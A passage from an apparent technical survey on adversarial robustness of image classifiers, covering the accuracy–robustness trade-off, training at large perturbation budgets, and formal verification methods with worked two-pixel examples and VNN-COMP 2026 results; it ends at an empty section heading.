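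These figures may understate the cost, because about a quarter of the defended CIFAR networks had extra training data and the ImageNet baselines come from a training recipe that later ones have improved on.

Training for a budget of 8/255 lowers accuracy about twice as much on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, probably because 100 classes are harder to tell apart than ten. On ImageNet, training for half that budget lowers accuracy about as much as 8/255 does on CIFAR-10, but the datasets differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of ε.

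A 2024 network by Amini and colleagues holds the CIFAR-10 record for robust accuracy, at 75.28%. The rankings include no networks from after 2024. Attacks succeed on about 20% of the images the record network classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is about 15 points below the limit of roughly 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues predicted, and its clean accuracy is 5.9 points below the 99.5% of the best undefended network.

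Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends partly on how common attacks are. The average defended CIFAR-10 network loses 7.6 percentage points of accuracy on clean images and gains 53.4 on attacked ones, assuming an undefended network misclassifies every attacked image. It therefore makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers alter more than about one image in eight. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, which they often are not.

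### An example where accuracy and robustness conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple problem in which no training method can avoid the loss of accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₁, equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak features equals ηy plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

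If d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the correct sign 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time.

With a budget of 0.06, an attacker can shift every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. This moves the mean of their average from 0.03y to −0.03y, so a classifier that uses the average's sign has 99.9% clean accuracy but only 0.1% robust accuracy. The attacker can't flip the strong feature's sign with any budget below 1, but that sign is correct only 95% of the time, so a classifier that uses it has 95% clean and robust accuracy.

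No combination of the features avoids this conflict. An exception is an example whose strong feature, x₁, has the opposite sign from its label. Exceptions from class +1 have x₁ = −1 and weak features that average 0.03. Ordinary examples from class −1 also have x₁ = −1, and the attack moves the average of their weak features from −0.03 to 0.03. The attacked examples then have the same distribution as the exceptions, so a classifier that labels most of the exceptions correctly must mislabel most of the attacked examples.

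Suppose the classifier's clean error is at most δ. The best case for robustness is that all its errors fall on exceptions, which make up 5% of the data. It then mislabels a share δ/0.05 of them and correctly labels the same share of attacked ordinary examples. Therefore

robust accuracy ≤ 0.95 × δ/0.05 = 19δ

For budgets of at least 2η, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. At a much smaller budget of 0.01, the weak features still average 0.02 in the right direction after an attack, and the sign of their average is correct 97.7% of the time. Using them is then better than relying on the strong feature even under attack, so the conflict between clean and robust accuracy depends on the budget.

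Tsipras and colleagues also found signs of a conflict between robustness and clean accuracy in real images. With few training images, adversarial training sometimes raised clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, probably because the attacked copies served as extra data. With the full training sets, it lowered clean accuracy, and larger budgets lowered it further.

### Separated classes allow both

Yang and colleagues reply that the classes overlap in this example but not in real image datasets. They measured a gap between CIFAR-10 classes that is nearly seven times the usual budget.

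They prove that a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust if the classes are far enough apart. Suppose any two possible images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and the classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. An image changed by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier labels it correctly.

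Both theorems are correct but make different assumptions about the data. The measured distances support Yang and colleagues, but those measurements cover only the images in the dataset. The classifier in the proof is also defined using every possible image of every class, while a real training program has 50,000 examples.

In their CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training with a budget of 0.031 produced a network with 99.8% clean accuracy and about 93% robust accuracy on its training images, but only 83.5% and 43.5% on test images. The network was flexible enough to be both accurate and robust, but most of its robustness did not carry over to new images.

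Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which switches off random units during training to discourage memorisation. They combined it with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. On SVHN, the house-number dataset, dropout raised one version of TRADES from 91.9% to 94.1% clean accuracy and from 54.4% to 62.4% robust accuracy. Since both rose, at least part of the usual loss in clean accuracy comes from the training method. On CIFAR-10 the gains were smaller, and the best clean accuracy among the robust networks was still about 7 points below the undefended network's 93.8%.

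Even when classes are separated, learning a robust classifier may be much harder than learning an accurate one. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) warns that a robust classifier is not necessarily learnable just because one exists and ordinary learning works well. Its "No Free Robustness" theorem concerns a family of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and perfect clean accuracy is easy to learn. The practical disagreement is therefore about how much robustness a method can learn from a realistic amount of data.

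In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) suggest a geometric reason why current methods fall short. They generated images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence and counted the directions in which these images vary. The count was about 3,060 out of 3,072 for an undefended CIFAR-10 network and about 250 for the most robust of 18 networks, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. They argue that networks accept far too many images as members of each class, which leaves every photograph close to a wrong class.

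However, the method itself produces part of this correlation. The search starts from random noise and stops once the network is confident. A fragile network becomes confident after only a tiny change, so its images are still almost pure noise and vary in nearly every direction.

### Which attack sizes force a trade-off?

*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) studies how fast a classifier's error can approach the lowest possible error as the number of training examples grows. The attacks move an input by a Euclidean distance of up to r, so the results do not carry over directly to L-infinity budgets.

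Suppose inputs lie on a line, where most points belong to class A but a short interval belongs to class B. A classifier that labels the interval correctly is accurate, but an attacker with budget r can change its answer for any point within r of either end. Labeling every point A removes this weakness but misclassifies the points in the interval. As r grows, ignoring wider intervals also improves robust accuracy, which lowers clean accuracy further.

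For sufficiently irregular class boundaries, Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can achieve the best possible learning rate for both clean and attacked inputs if r tends to 0 but is much larger than a threshold. When the class probabilities are equally smooth in every direction, the threshold is of order

n^(−(β + 1)/(2β + d))

Here d is the number of input values, and β, which is at most 1 in this result, measures how smoothly the class probabilities change.

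In the worked example, d = 1 and β = 1, so the threshold is n^(−2/3). At the larger radius r = n^(−1/2), the best possible excess error under attack shrinks like n^(−3/8). If the method must also learn at the best rate on clean inputs, its excess error under attack shrinks only like n^(−1/3). The second error is larger by a factor of n^(1/24), or about 1.8 for a million examples, ignoring constant factors. Both errors still tend to zero, so in this example the conflict is about how fast the method learns.

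The result provides little guidance for photographs. With β = 1, d = 3,072 and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the threshold formula gives 0.99, and the theorem covers only radii much smaller than 1, so there are almost no radii at which the predicted conflict could occur. The theory also assumes that any combination of input values can occur, including ambiguous ones, whereas Yang and colleagues assume a gap between classes.

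### Training at 16/255

People can still recognise some CIFAR-10 images after changes of 16/255. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) wanted networks to resist such changes too. They first trained a ResNet-18 with four existing methods at 8/255 and at 16/255. They tested the networks with AutoAttack at 8/255 and with GAMA, another strong gradient attack, at 16/255. Each cell below gives the result for training at 8/255, then at 16/255.

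| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 81.1% → 64.9% | 48.6% → 46.2% | 15.8% → 26.7% |
| FAT (stops each attack early) | 84.4% → 75.3% | 48.1% → 47.3% | 15.2% → 22.9% |
| TRADES | 80.5% → 75.3% | 49.4% → 35.1% | 19.3% → 10.1% |
| AWP (TRADES that also perturbs the weights) | 80.5% → 71.6% | 49.9% → 40.6% | 19.7% → 15.9% |

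The larger training budget lowered clean accuracy and robust accuracy at 8/255 for every method, so overdesigning has limits. TRADES and AWP even became less robust at 16/255, the budget used in training. PGD adversarial training gained 11 points of robust accuracy at 16/255 but lost 16 points of clean accuracy.

Addepalli and colleagues attribute the damage to training labels that no longer fit the perturbed images. For example, an attack at 16/255 can make a frog look partly like a deer, but the image is still labeled "frog". They also cite Shaeiri and colleagues, who found that training at large budgets stops making progress very early.

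Their own method, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, starts with attacks at 4/255 and gradually raises the budget to 16/255. Above 12/255 it alternates between an attack that penalises visible differences, so that the original label is more likely to fit, and an ordinary attack that may change the image's class. For images from the ordinary attack, training moves the network's output towards a blend of its outputs on the clean image and on a strongly attacked one, so the network does not have to predict the original label.

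The resulting network had 80.2% clean accuracy and, under AutoAttack, 50.9% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 22.1% at 16/255. The best AWP network with similar clean accuracy had 49.9% and 19.2% robust accuracy at those budgets. A network adversarially trained with PGD at 16/255 was more robust at that budget, but its clean accuracy was 15 points lower.

Tests with parts of the method removed suggest that label conflicts are only part of the problem. Training at a fixed 16/255 without either special treatment gave 71.6% clean accuracy. Using a gradually increasing budget instead raised this to 77.2%, and adding the two treatments raised it to 80.2%. The gradual schedule accounts for nearly two thirds of the improvement. The schedule may help by making training easier, but it also reduces the number of images whose class changes during training.

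The method uses the network's own outputs in place of human labels on attacked images, which is a weakness because robust networks' class boundaries can differ considerably from people's. Addepalli and colleagues also assume that attacks up to 12/255 leave the label unchanged, but Bartoldson and colleagues found some apparent changes of class at 8/255 in their relabelling study.

### A separate budget for each image

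Addepalli and colleagues observed that high-contrast images often keep their class at large budgets, while low-contrast images can change class at smaller budgets. SVHN has many low-contrast images, so they treated 4/255 instead of 8/255 as the largest invisible change on that dataset. A budget chosen for each image could better reflect these differences.

Existing methods mostly use the network to choose each image's budget. *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025) describes max-margin adversarial training, which picks the ε for each image that maximises its margin. Customized Adversarial Training also varies the budget by image and adjusts the target label to match, so that the network is not trained to have full confidence on a heavily altered image. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) ranks the images in each batch by the network's confidence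 and sets their budgets by rank.

These rules adapt the difficulty of training to the network, but a person might not give the altered image the same label even when the network is confident or has a large margin. For example, a network may classify a faint, low-contrast picture easily and so be trained on it with a budget large enough to change what a person sees in it. These methods also leave the specification unchanged, because the standard tests still apply one budget to every image.

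## How does the budget affect whether robustness can be proved?

For a given network and image, a verifier can usually prove the specification at very small budgets, and an attack can usually refute it at large ones. Neither succeeds in the time available for a range of budgets in between. The width of this range depends on the verifier and on the network's size and training. For a large adversarially trained network, the range can include the budget used in training.

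### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two pixel values, two ReLUs and the margin

m(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5

For the image x = (0.5, 0.4), the inputs to the two ReLUs are 0.9 and 0.1, so the margin is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.3. The ball is a square in which x₁ runs from 0.5 − ε to 0.5 + ε and x₂ from 0.4 − ε to 0.4 + ε.

Where both ReLU inputs are positive, the ReLUs leave them unchanged and the margin simplifies to 2x₂ − 0.5. Its lowest value is 0.3 − 2ε, at x₂ = 0.4 − ε. Where x₁ − x₂ is negative, the second ReLU gives 0 and the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.5 − 2ε there. The true minimum over the ball is therefore 0.3 − 2ε, and the specification holds for every budget below 0.15.

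Nobody can find the true minimum by hand for a network with thousands of ReLUs, so a verifier computes a lower bound on it. If the bound is positive, the specification holds. If it is negative, the network may still be robust, because the true minimum may be positive.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the least computationally intensive way to get such a bound. It replaces each value in the network with a lower and an upper limit and passes both through every layer.

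In the example, x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.9 − 2ε and 0.9 + 2ε, and x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.1 − 2ε and 0.1 + 2ε. The margin is lowest when the first ReLU is as small as possible and the second as large as possible, so IBP gives

(0.9 − 2ε) − (0.1 + 2ε) − 0.5 = 0.3 − 4ε

This bound is positive only for budgets below 0.075, half the true limit. It is too low because it combines the smallest value of the first ReLU, reached at x₁ = 0.5 − ε, with the largest value of the second, reached at x₁ = 0.5 + ε. These cannot occur together, but IBP keeps only the range of each value and loses the fact that both ReLUs depend on the same x₁.

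The same loss occurs at every layer of a larger network. If a layer computes Wx + c and each input can vary by r on either side of its centre, IBP lets each output vary by |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For a unit with 1,000 inputs and weights of average size 0.01, the possible variation grows tenfold. Five such layers would multiply it by 100,000, before accounting for any reduction from the ReLUs. IBP therefore fails to prove robustness for an ordinary deep network at nearly any budget of interest.

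### Replacing a ReLU with straight lines

A tighter method tracks how each value depends on the pixels. It is exact as long as each ReLU's input stays on one side of zero. In the example, this holds up to ε = 0.05, so the method finds the true minimum, 0.3 − 2ε, in that range.

Above 0.05, x₁ − x₂ can be negative or positive within the ball, so the second ReLU is unstable. No single straight line matches it any more, but two lines can enclose it. If the input b of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

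ReLU(b) ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l)

The right-hand side is the straight line from 0 at b = l to u at b = u. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a lower bound. Replacing the ReLU with such lines is called linear relaxation.

At ε = 0.1, x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so the second ReLU is at most 0.75(x₁ − x₂ + 0.1). Substituting this into the margin gives

m(x) ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.575

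This expression is lowest at the corner x₁ = 0.4, x₂ = 0.3, where it equals 0.05. The relaxation therefore proves the specification at a budget of 0.1, where IBP fails because its lower bound is −0.1. For budgets of 0.05 and above, the relaxation's lower bound is 0.35 − 3ε, which is positive up to about 0.117.

| Budget | IBP bound | Linear relaxation | True minimum | Cheapest way to settle the case |
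|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.22 | IBP |
| 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.16 | IBP |
| 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Linear relaxation |
| 0.14 | −0.26 | −0.07 | 0.02 | Branch and bound |
| 0.16 | −0.34 | −0.13 | −0.02 | An attack |

A larger budget makes robustness harder to prove because it lowers the true minimum, which leaves less room for error, and increases the error of the bound. In this example, the relaxation's error is ε − 0.05, which exceeds the true minimum once ε reaches about 0.117. IBP's error is larger, at 2ε, so IBP fails at a smaller budget.

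### Branch and bound

At ε = 0.14 the relaxation gives a lower bound of about −0.07, although the true minimum is 0.02. Branch and bound resolves this by splitting the problem at the unstable ReLU and bounding each side separately.

If x₁ − x₂ is at least 0, the second ReLU leaves its input unchanged and the margin is 2x₂ − 0.5. Since x₂ is at least 0.26, the margin is at least 0.02. If x₁ − x₂ is at most 0, the ReLU outputs 0 and the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.36 + 0.26 − 0.5 = 0.12. Both bounds are positive and the two cases cover the whole ball, so the specification holds.

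At ε = 0.16, no amount of splitting could prove robustness, because the ball contains the input (0.5, 0.24), whose margin is 0.74 − 0.26 − 0.5 = −0.02. One step of the fast gradient sign method finds this input. Near the original image the margin is 2x₂ − 0.5, so the step lowers x₂ and leaves x₁ unchanged.

With k unstable ReLUs there are up to 2ᵏ cases, about a million for 20 units and about 10³⁰ for 100. Verifiers seldom check them all, because they compute a new bound after each split and drop a branch as soon as its bound is positive. They can also stop at the first counterexample, since one is enough to refute the specification. Boetius and colleagues call verifiers that do this early-exit verifiers, as opposed to optimal verifiers, which go on to find the worst image in the ball.

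*α,β-CROWN*, one of the strongest current verifiers, combines these steps on graphics processors. The α refers to the slopes of the lower lines, which the program adjusts to tighten the bounds. The β refers to how it includes the conditions from each split when computing the bounds.

The mixed-integer method of Tjeng and colleagues gives the same problem to a general optimisation program. It describes an unstable ReLU with output z by linear inequalities and a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

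z ≥ 0, z ≥ b, z ≤ ua, z ≤ b − l(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces z = b, and a = 0 forces z = 0. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the largest possible z lies on the upper line of the linear relaxation. The solver starts from this relaxed problem and branches on the values of a, so it too performs a form of branch and bound.

For networks with few inputs, a verifier can divide the ball into smaller boxes. This works well for ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, but halving the range of every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image just once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

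### Why no known verifier is always fast

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding exactly whether the ball contains a counterexample is NP-complete. The hard part is finding which ReLUs must be on and which must be off. Once those settings are specified, the network becomes linear, and linear programming can quickly determine whether they allow a counterexample.

The difficulty becomes clear from 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem. It asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C". A ReLU network can encode the list by using one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

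m(x) = Σ ReLU(1 − number of true terms in the clause) + Σ (xᵢ − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1))

The first sum runs over the clauses and the second over the variables. In a clause, "A" contributes x_A to the number of true terms and "not B" contributes 1 − x_B. The first sum is zero when every clause has a true term. The second sum is zero only if every xᵢ is 0 or 1, which rules out fractional values. The margin is therefore never negative, and it reaches zero only at values that satisfy every clause.

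If every pixel value in an image is 0.5 and the budget is also 0.5, the network is robust on that image exactly when the clauses have no solution. A verifier that was always fast would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which no known algorithm does. A small budget doesn't remove this difficulty, because multiplying the input weights by a suitable factor turns the same 3-SAT problem into a robustness question at a budget of 1/255.

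This result concerns the worst case, and many actual cases are much easier. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, an annual comparison of verifiers, includes 100 networks built in a similar way from 3-SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables. Four of the 13 tools solved all of them, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). On networks for real tasks, however, hard cases often can't be solved with any reasonable amount of computing, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) notes.

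### Unstable ReLUs and running time as the ball grows

A larger ball lets the input to each ReLU vary over a wider range, so more of these ranges include zero. *α,β-CROWN* and similar programs use calculated bounds rather than the true ranges. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) explains that an exact verifier has to consider branching whenever the calculated lower bound is negative and the upper bound is positive, even if the true range does not include zero. Loose bounds in one layer therefore make more units in the next layer meet this condition and count as unstable, which loosens the bounds further.

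Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, measured this on MNIST. They ran *α,β-CROWN* on 1,000 images with a limit of 120 seconds per image. The table shows results for two networks they trained on PGD attacks at a budget of 0.3, a small one with about 0.16 million parameters and a large one with 1.9 million.

| Network | Test budget | Unstable ReLUs | Images proved robust | Average time | Accuracy under 100-step PGD |
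|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.1 | 15.3% | 95.0% | 4.7 s | 95.9% |
| Small | 0.2 | 34.3% | 86.7% | 12.8 s | 91.8% |
| Small | 0.3 | 59.3% | 35.5% | 64.3 s | 83.3% |
| Large | 0.1 | 30.7% | 87.8% | 19.0 s | 97.6% |
| Large | 0.2 | 90.0% | 0.2% | 113.0 s | 95.5% |
| Large | 0.3 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 106.6 s | 91.3% |

Doubling the budget from 0.1 to 0.2 reduced the share of images on which the large network was proved robust from 88% to almost nothing, while its accuracy under attack fell by only two percentage points. The network may well be robust on most of these images, but the verifier could not prove it within two minutes. The large network also withstands attacks better than the small one at every budget in the table, yet it is harder to verify.

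The large network's average time fell slightly when the budget rose from 0.2 to 0.3, although the verifier proved nothing at 0.3. Every undecided image took the full 120 seconds, so the drop came from images with a counterexample, which an attack can find quickly. At larger budgets, attacks would find counterexamples for more of the images.

The number of unstable units does not alone determine whether the verifier can prove robustness. Liu and colleagues also trained a version of the large network to keep its ReLUs stable. At a budget of 0.3, about half of its units were stable, compared with none in the ordinary version, but the verifier still proved no images robust.

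*Knowing When to Stop* (2019) found the same three ranges of budget for a different property. The paper tested whether an attack could make a network that reads several digits from an image produce too long an output. With 30 minutes per image, a mixed-integer solver proved robustness at small budgets, and attacks succeeded at large ones. At the budgets in between, neither method gave an answer for a large share of images.

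### Searching for the largest provable budget

A proof of robustness at one budget also holds at all smaller budgets, and a counterexample at one budget also holds at all larger ones. A verifier can therefore find an image's smallest failing radius by repeatedly testing a budget between the largest one proved and the smallest one refuted, as *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes. In the two-pixel example, four midpoint tests starting from the range 0 to 0.5 narrow the radius to between 0.125 and 0.156.

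On real networks, the last few tests take the most computation because they are close to the failing radius. Just below that radius, the true minimum is barely positive, so the bound has to be almost exact to prove robustness. Counterexamples exist just above it, but they are hard to find because they occupy only a small part of the ball.

Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, searched for this boundary on three small MNIST networks. They tested budgets between 0.001 and 0.4 on ten images, first in steps of 0.02 and then in steps of 0.002 near the boundary. Of 798 runs, 285 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample, 474 in a timeout after one hour, and three in errors.

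These counts overstate how hard verification is with the best tools. Bosman and colleagues added runs near the boundary, where timeouts are most common. They also used SYMPHONY, a general-purpose solver that does not run attacks, and they believe that counterexamples exist for many of the runs that timed out. So large balls are easy only for a verifier that also tries an attack.

When Bosman and colleagues started a search from the solver's records of a proof at another budget, the average time for further proofs on one network fell from 538 seconds to 16. The same approach settled 170 cases that had timed out after an hour. Starting from an earlier counterexample was less reliable. For cases that the solver could already refute from scratch, the average time rose from 142 seconds to 731.

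### Results from the 2026 competition

The 2026 competition had 30 sets of problems, called benchmarks, up from 25 in 2025. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams took part that year. In 2026, teams earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. *α,β-CROWN* won the main track, settling 3,164 of the track's 3,373 cases. Vibecheck, which its two developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

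Most of these cases have nothing to do with photographs. The image benchmarks below are harder, and the results are those of *α,β-CROWN*.

| Networks and budget | Parameters | Time limit per case | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10, 1/255 | About 70,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Residual networks on CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
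| Residual network on TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Binarized networks on traffic signs, 1 to 15 steps | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Some of the 18 VGG-16 cases allow changes to all 150,528 pixel values, but others allow a change to only a single pixel. When only one pixel can change, most of the network's ReLUs may remain stable, however many parameters it has. The VGG-16 result therefore does not mean that verifiers can now handle ImageNet networks at the usual 4/255.

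By contrast, the vision transformers have only about 70,000 parameters, and the budget is the smallest in common use. Transformers contain operations such as multiplication and softmax (which turns scores into shares that add up to one), and a verifier has to enclose these between lines as well. The networks were trained mainly on attacked images, with budgets of 1/255 and 2/255.

The benchmark's organisers filtered the images, so these figures don't estimate how many ordinary test images a verifier can handle. For the transformers, they removed every image that a simple linear relaxation could prove robust or for which a strong attack could find a counterexample. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they also removed the easily proved images, but kept some with known counterexamples to check the verifiers.

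SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, shows how much the proofs depend on branching. It runs PGD and then a linear relaxation, without splitting any ReLUs. On CIFAR-100 it found all 33 counterexamples that *α,β-CROWN* found, but it proved none of the images robust. The comparison exaggerates the weakness of plain relaxation because the benchmark leaves out the images that are easiest to prove robust. It still suggests that counterexamples are much easier to find than proofs.

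A newer benchmark tests networks trained to make their robustness provable, with budgets of 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on TinyImageNet. Ladner and colleagues report the results of running *α,β-CROWN* beforehand on 10,000 images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It left 6.6% and 14.3% of the images undecided for the two networks at 2/255, but only 1.3% for each of the two at 8/255.

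This is consistent with the rule that larger balls are harder to verify, which compares budgets for one fixed network. Here each budget has its own networks, and those for 8/255 are probably less flexible in exchange for tight bounds. In all, 2,994 of the 60,000 attempts timed out, and those alone took more than 830 hours of computing. The competition used 60 of these images, chosen to include many difficult ones, and *α,β-CROWN* settled 38.

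### Why adversarial training does not make proofs easy

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the perturbed images that PGD finds. That loss depends only on the network's outputs, while a verifier's bounds also depend on how the network computes those outputs. Two networks can therefore give identical outputs for every image and still differ greatly in how easily a verifier can prove them robust.

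Suppose we add the terms 5·ReLU(x₁) − 5·ReLU(x₁) to the two-pixel network, using two separate units. The terms cancel, so every margin stays the same and every attack has the same result. But IBP takes the lowest value of one unit and the highest value of the other, which lowers its bound by 10ε to 0.3 − 14ε. IBP therefore proves the specification only for ε below about 0.021, instead of 0.075. A linear relaxation would account for the cancellation, but it would also lose precision if the two units were unstable.

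The competition's ReLUSplitter benchmark applies this idea deliberately. It replaces stable ReLUs with combinations of unstable ones that compute the same function. For example, any value v equals

ReLU(v − t) − ReLU(t − v) + t

and both ReLUs are unstable if t lies inside the range of v. *α,β-CROWN* and Vibecheck settled all 120 original and altered cases in the benchmark, but SuperSimple settled only 52.

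Ordinary adversarial training doesn't discourage such cancellations or keep ReLUs away from zero. A network can therefore learn to resist attacks through many small, offsetting effects that a verifier cannot easily combine. De Palma reports that, despite years of progress in verification, verifiers fail to prove in a reasonable time that adversarially trained networks are robust.

Adversarial training can make robustness easier to prove even at budgets well below the one used in training. For the small MNIST network that Liu and colleagues trained at 0.3, robustness at 0.1 could be proved on 95% of images, usually within seconds. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) similarly found that, for networks whose units output only two values, proofs at the same test budget were faster when the training budget was larger. For one small CIFAR-10 network, the average solving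 time at the smallest test budget was 1.3 milliseconds after training at 2/255 and 0.9 milliseconds after training at 8/255.

A failed proof at the training budget is weak evidence against a network's robustness. The network may have an undiscovered counterexample, but proofs at this budget usually fail for large adversarially trained networks whether or not one exists.

### What the proof covers

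A verifier proves a statement about one network file and one file that describes the ball and the permitted answers. The competition uses a format called VNN-LIB for the second file. In its original version, the two-pixel example at ε = 0.1 looks like this, with X_0 and X_1 for the pixel values and Y_0 for the margin:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
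(assert (>= X_0 0.4))
(assert (<= X_0 0.6))
(assert (>= X_1 0.3))
(assert (<= X_1 0.5))
(assert (<= Y_0 0.0))
```

The file lists the conditions that a counterexample must meet. If no values meet them all, the verifier returns "unsat", short for unsatisfiable, and the specification holds. "Sat" means that a counterexample exists. For a CIFAR-10 image, the file contains 6,144 limits, two for each pixel value, and a condition that at least one of the nine wrong classes scores at least as high as the correct one.

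This file contains only the limits calculated from the budget, not the budget itself. If the calculation is wrong, for example because someone rounded 8/255 down or used the wrong pixel scale, the resulting proof is valid but applies to the wrong ball. If cropping or resizing happens before the steps in the network file, the proof covers only changes to the cropped or resized image.

The first version of VNN-LIB had no precisely defined grammar, so verifiers differed slightly in the files they accepted. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and shared software for reading it. Every benchmark in the main track of that year's competition was available in the new version.

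The verifier may also contain errors. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample; *α,β-CROWN* did so once. Such errors are hard to detect when nobody knows the right answer. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer cases, 77 more than *α,β-CROWN*, and received full points. But the benchmark contains almost no cases with known counterexamples, so it offered little chance of catching a false proof. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Its result needs independent confirmation. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

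A proof may also fail to hold for the network as it runs, because most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while computers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation. In the two-pixel example with ε = 0.149999999, the true minimum is 0.000000002. The usual 32-bit format cannot distinguish numbers near 0.5 that are this close together, so the network could misclassify an image that the proof covers.

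The competition used to allow a small tolerance when it checked counterexamples, so one tool could prove a specification while another refuted it, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample has had to meet the original conditions exactly when the organisers run the network in a fixed software environment. If it misses the output condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the organisers do not use the counterexample to reject another tool's proof.

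Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested how much rounding matters in practice. He studied Euclidean balls and a certifier that bounds how fast a network's scores can change. This certifier assumes exact arithmetic, as verifiers for L-infinity balls usually do. For three normally trained networks, he found false certificates only at budgets between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search through 8-bit images found none at the budgets normally used for these networks.

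The result was different when Murray deliberately altered an MNIST network's weights, adding 1,000,000 to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. But neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1,000,000 are about 0.06 apart, so rounding destroys much of the detail in the scores. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier still declared 9,549 of the 10,000 images robust. For 24 of these, Murray found an 8-bit image within the budget that the network classified differently. With a similar change to a CIFAR-10 network, he refuted 370 of the certificates (7.9%).

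Rounding is thus unlikely to invalidate a proof for a network from a trusted source unless the margin is extremely small, but it is a serious concern if an adversary could have supplied the weights. Some verifiers account for rounding, but this can make their bounds much looser. Murray found that one such tool, GPUPoly, could prove almost nothing in 32-bit arithmetic on four of five image networks.

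## How much robustness can be certified at each budget?

Verifiers can seldom prove that an adversarially trained network is robust at its training budget, so researchers who want guarantees train networks to be easier to verify. The best of these networks provably meet the specification on about 65% of CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255 and about 42% at 8/255. The most robust adversarially trained network withstands AutoAttack on about 75% of the images at 8/255, but passing this test does not prove that it is robust on those images.

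### Putting the bound into the loss

Adversarial training lowers the loss on an attacked image. Certified training lowers a loss computed from a verifier's bound, usually the IBP bound.

In the two-pixel network from the previous section, the margin on the original image is 0.3. At ε = 0.1, the lowest true margin is 0.1, and IBP gives a lower bound of −0.1. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss for a margin m is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is 0.55 on the original image, 0.64 on the worst image in the ball and 0.74 for the IBP bound. The true worst-case loss is always at least the loss an attack finds and at most the loss computed from a bound.

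Training with the full budget from the start tends to fail. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) found in *Certified Training* that most linear and convolutional layers widen IBP's intervals by a factor of 10 to 100. Early in training, the intervals can therefore be much wider than any difference between the classes, and the easiest way to reduce the loss is to make the network's output the same for every image. Training programs avoid this by raising ε gradually from zero. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma trains for 160 passes through the data, using clean images for the first and raising the budget over the next 80. The original IBP method needed hundreds of passes to raise the budget, according to Kaulen and colleagues. Better starting weights and normalisation layers have since shortened this stage.

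### Why loose bounds train better

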